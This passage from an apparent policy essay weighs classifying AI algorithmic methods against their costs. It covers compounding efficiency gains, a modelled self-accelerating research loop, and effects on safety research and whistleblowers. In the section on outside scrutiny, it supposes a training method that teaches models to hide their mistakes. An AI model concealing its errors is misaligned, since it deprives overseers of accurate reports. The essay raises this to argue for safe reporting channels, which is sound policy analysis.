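|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
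| 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 81 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 2.7 | 60 | about 13 million |

Over 90 days, the choice of estimate makes little difference, because even the highest gives less than a threefold advantage, well below the tenfold gap in spending on computing power between Anthropic and the two Chinese developers. The four-year figures are much less believable. Epoch AI notes in its essay that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Much of the improvement probably came from better training data, which a rival cannot copy just by hearing about a method.

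The formula also leaves out the rival's own research. If the leader's methods improve tenfold each year and a rival working alone manages fivefold, the leader's advantage is twofold after one year, not tenfold, and 16-fold after four years, not 10,000-fold. Therefore, *t* should be the delay that secrecy causes, which may be much shorter than the time the secret lasts.

Keeping a method secret denies a rival, at most, the computing power that the method saves. If the transformer cut the computing power needed to a seventh, hiding it for a decade would have left rivals needing only seven times as much. A rival with few chips also gains less from methods that work best in large training runs.

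Secrecy also slows the people who keep it. Aschenbrenner would accept working at 90 per cent of full speed, which means the leader would lose about 37 days of progress every year, whatever the value of *g*. The American lead would grow only if the rules delayed rivals by more than 37 days a year beyond the delay that companies' existing secrecy already causes.

### Testing the case for classification

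The case for classification begins with the claim that algorithmic insights matter. The evidence supports this claim, since even the low estimate of *g* gives a useful gain every year.

The claim that officials can recognise important insights before they spread is much weaker, at least for a broad law. A narrow list might work better. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish far more about the science of AI, because they think most leading American and Chinese developers already understand it. But they make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge.

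Such a rule resembles the advice of the 1990s nuclear reviews to guard fewer secrets more closely. It could have protected something like the graphite measurement of 1940, a single result that German scientists got wrong. The AI equivalent might be a method that looks useless on small models but works very well on large ones. A rival with few chips could try it, see no benefit and abandon it. To apply the rule, officials would have to know what Chinese companies have discovered. Fist and colleagues separately recommend that American intelligence agencies collect more information about Chinese AI research, which would help. A company would still have to recognise the breakthrough and report it before its staff told outsiders.

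The record gives little reason to expect anyone to contain a broad set of insights for years. Despite the leading American companies' secrecy, the measured lags behind them since 2024 have mostly been two to eight months, and some of that lag comes from chips rather than secrecy. A classification law would have to improve on what the companies already achieve.

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends partly on how much a few months matter. They could matter a great deal if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a feedback loop in which AI systems keep making research faster without more chips or human researchers. To sustain the loop, the systems must take over more research tasks and do each task with less computing power. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different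 assumptions. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

In such a world, the simple formula would greatly understate a lead. If research went ten times as fast, 90 days would bring as much progress as 900 days do now. With *g* at 10, the factor would be about 290 instead of 1.8. This is the best argument for secrecy about frontier methods, especially methods for automating research. But it assumes that the rival does not accelerate too. AI systems that can do research could also rediscover a competitor's methods more quickly, so a lead might shrink in days even as each day became more valuable. The leader would be safest if it also had far more chips, which again makes chips at least as important as secrets.

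### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Tadepalli's work also shows how secrecy can make the danger harder to assess. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration would sustain itself, more than all the other inputs together. Better information about this rate would help most in judging whether the danger is real, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic researchers have sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but they published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to estimate automation indirectly.

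A law that classified "all data concerning" better training methods could cover both kinds of information, although neither explains how to carry out those methods. A foreign developer that learned that efficiency had improved fivefold would not know how to repeat the gain, though it might learn that a line of research was worth pursuing. In 2025 testimony published by CSET, the Georgetown centre she now leads, Toner argued that the government has a critical interest both in protecting the companies' secrets and in understanding what they are building, and that it can pursue the two together. That is easier if the law separates methods from evidence about risk, which a born-secret law with a broad definition would not do.

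Secrecy could also make people afraid to report danger. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. To explain the problem to an outside expert, the engineer may have to describe the method. Under a classification law, doing so could be a crime unless the expert had a clearance. Fist and colleagues favour a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and another that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. Congress could give these reports a secure channel, but only cleared people could then check whether officials had responded sensibly.

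Supporters of secrecy can reply that cleared experts may be enough. The nuclear agency and Anthropic built a filter for dangerous questions without publishing nuclear secrets. This is a reasonable answer for a narrow danger with a few recognised specialists. It is much less convincing for AI systems in general, because researchers still disagree about which failures to look for, and a small group may share the same blind spots.

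Whether to classify safety methods is a harder question. A government that wanted to protect its lead might have classified training models on people's ratings, because it also makes them more useful. Researchers described the technique publicly in 2017, and developers everywhere could then use it. If a rival will have a comparable model within months anyway, withholding a safety method may gain little time and leave the world with a less safe model. This argument for publishing is strongest for methods that mainly make AI easier to control, and weaker for those that also make it much more capable.
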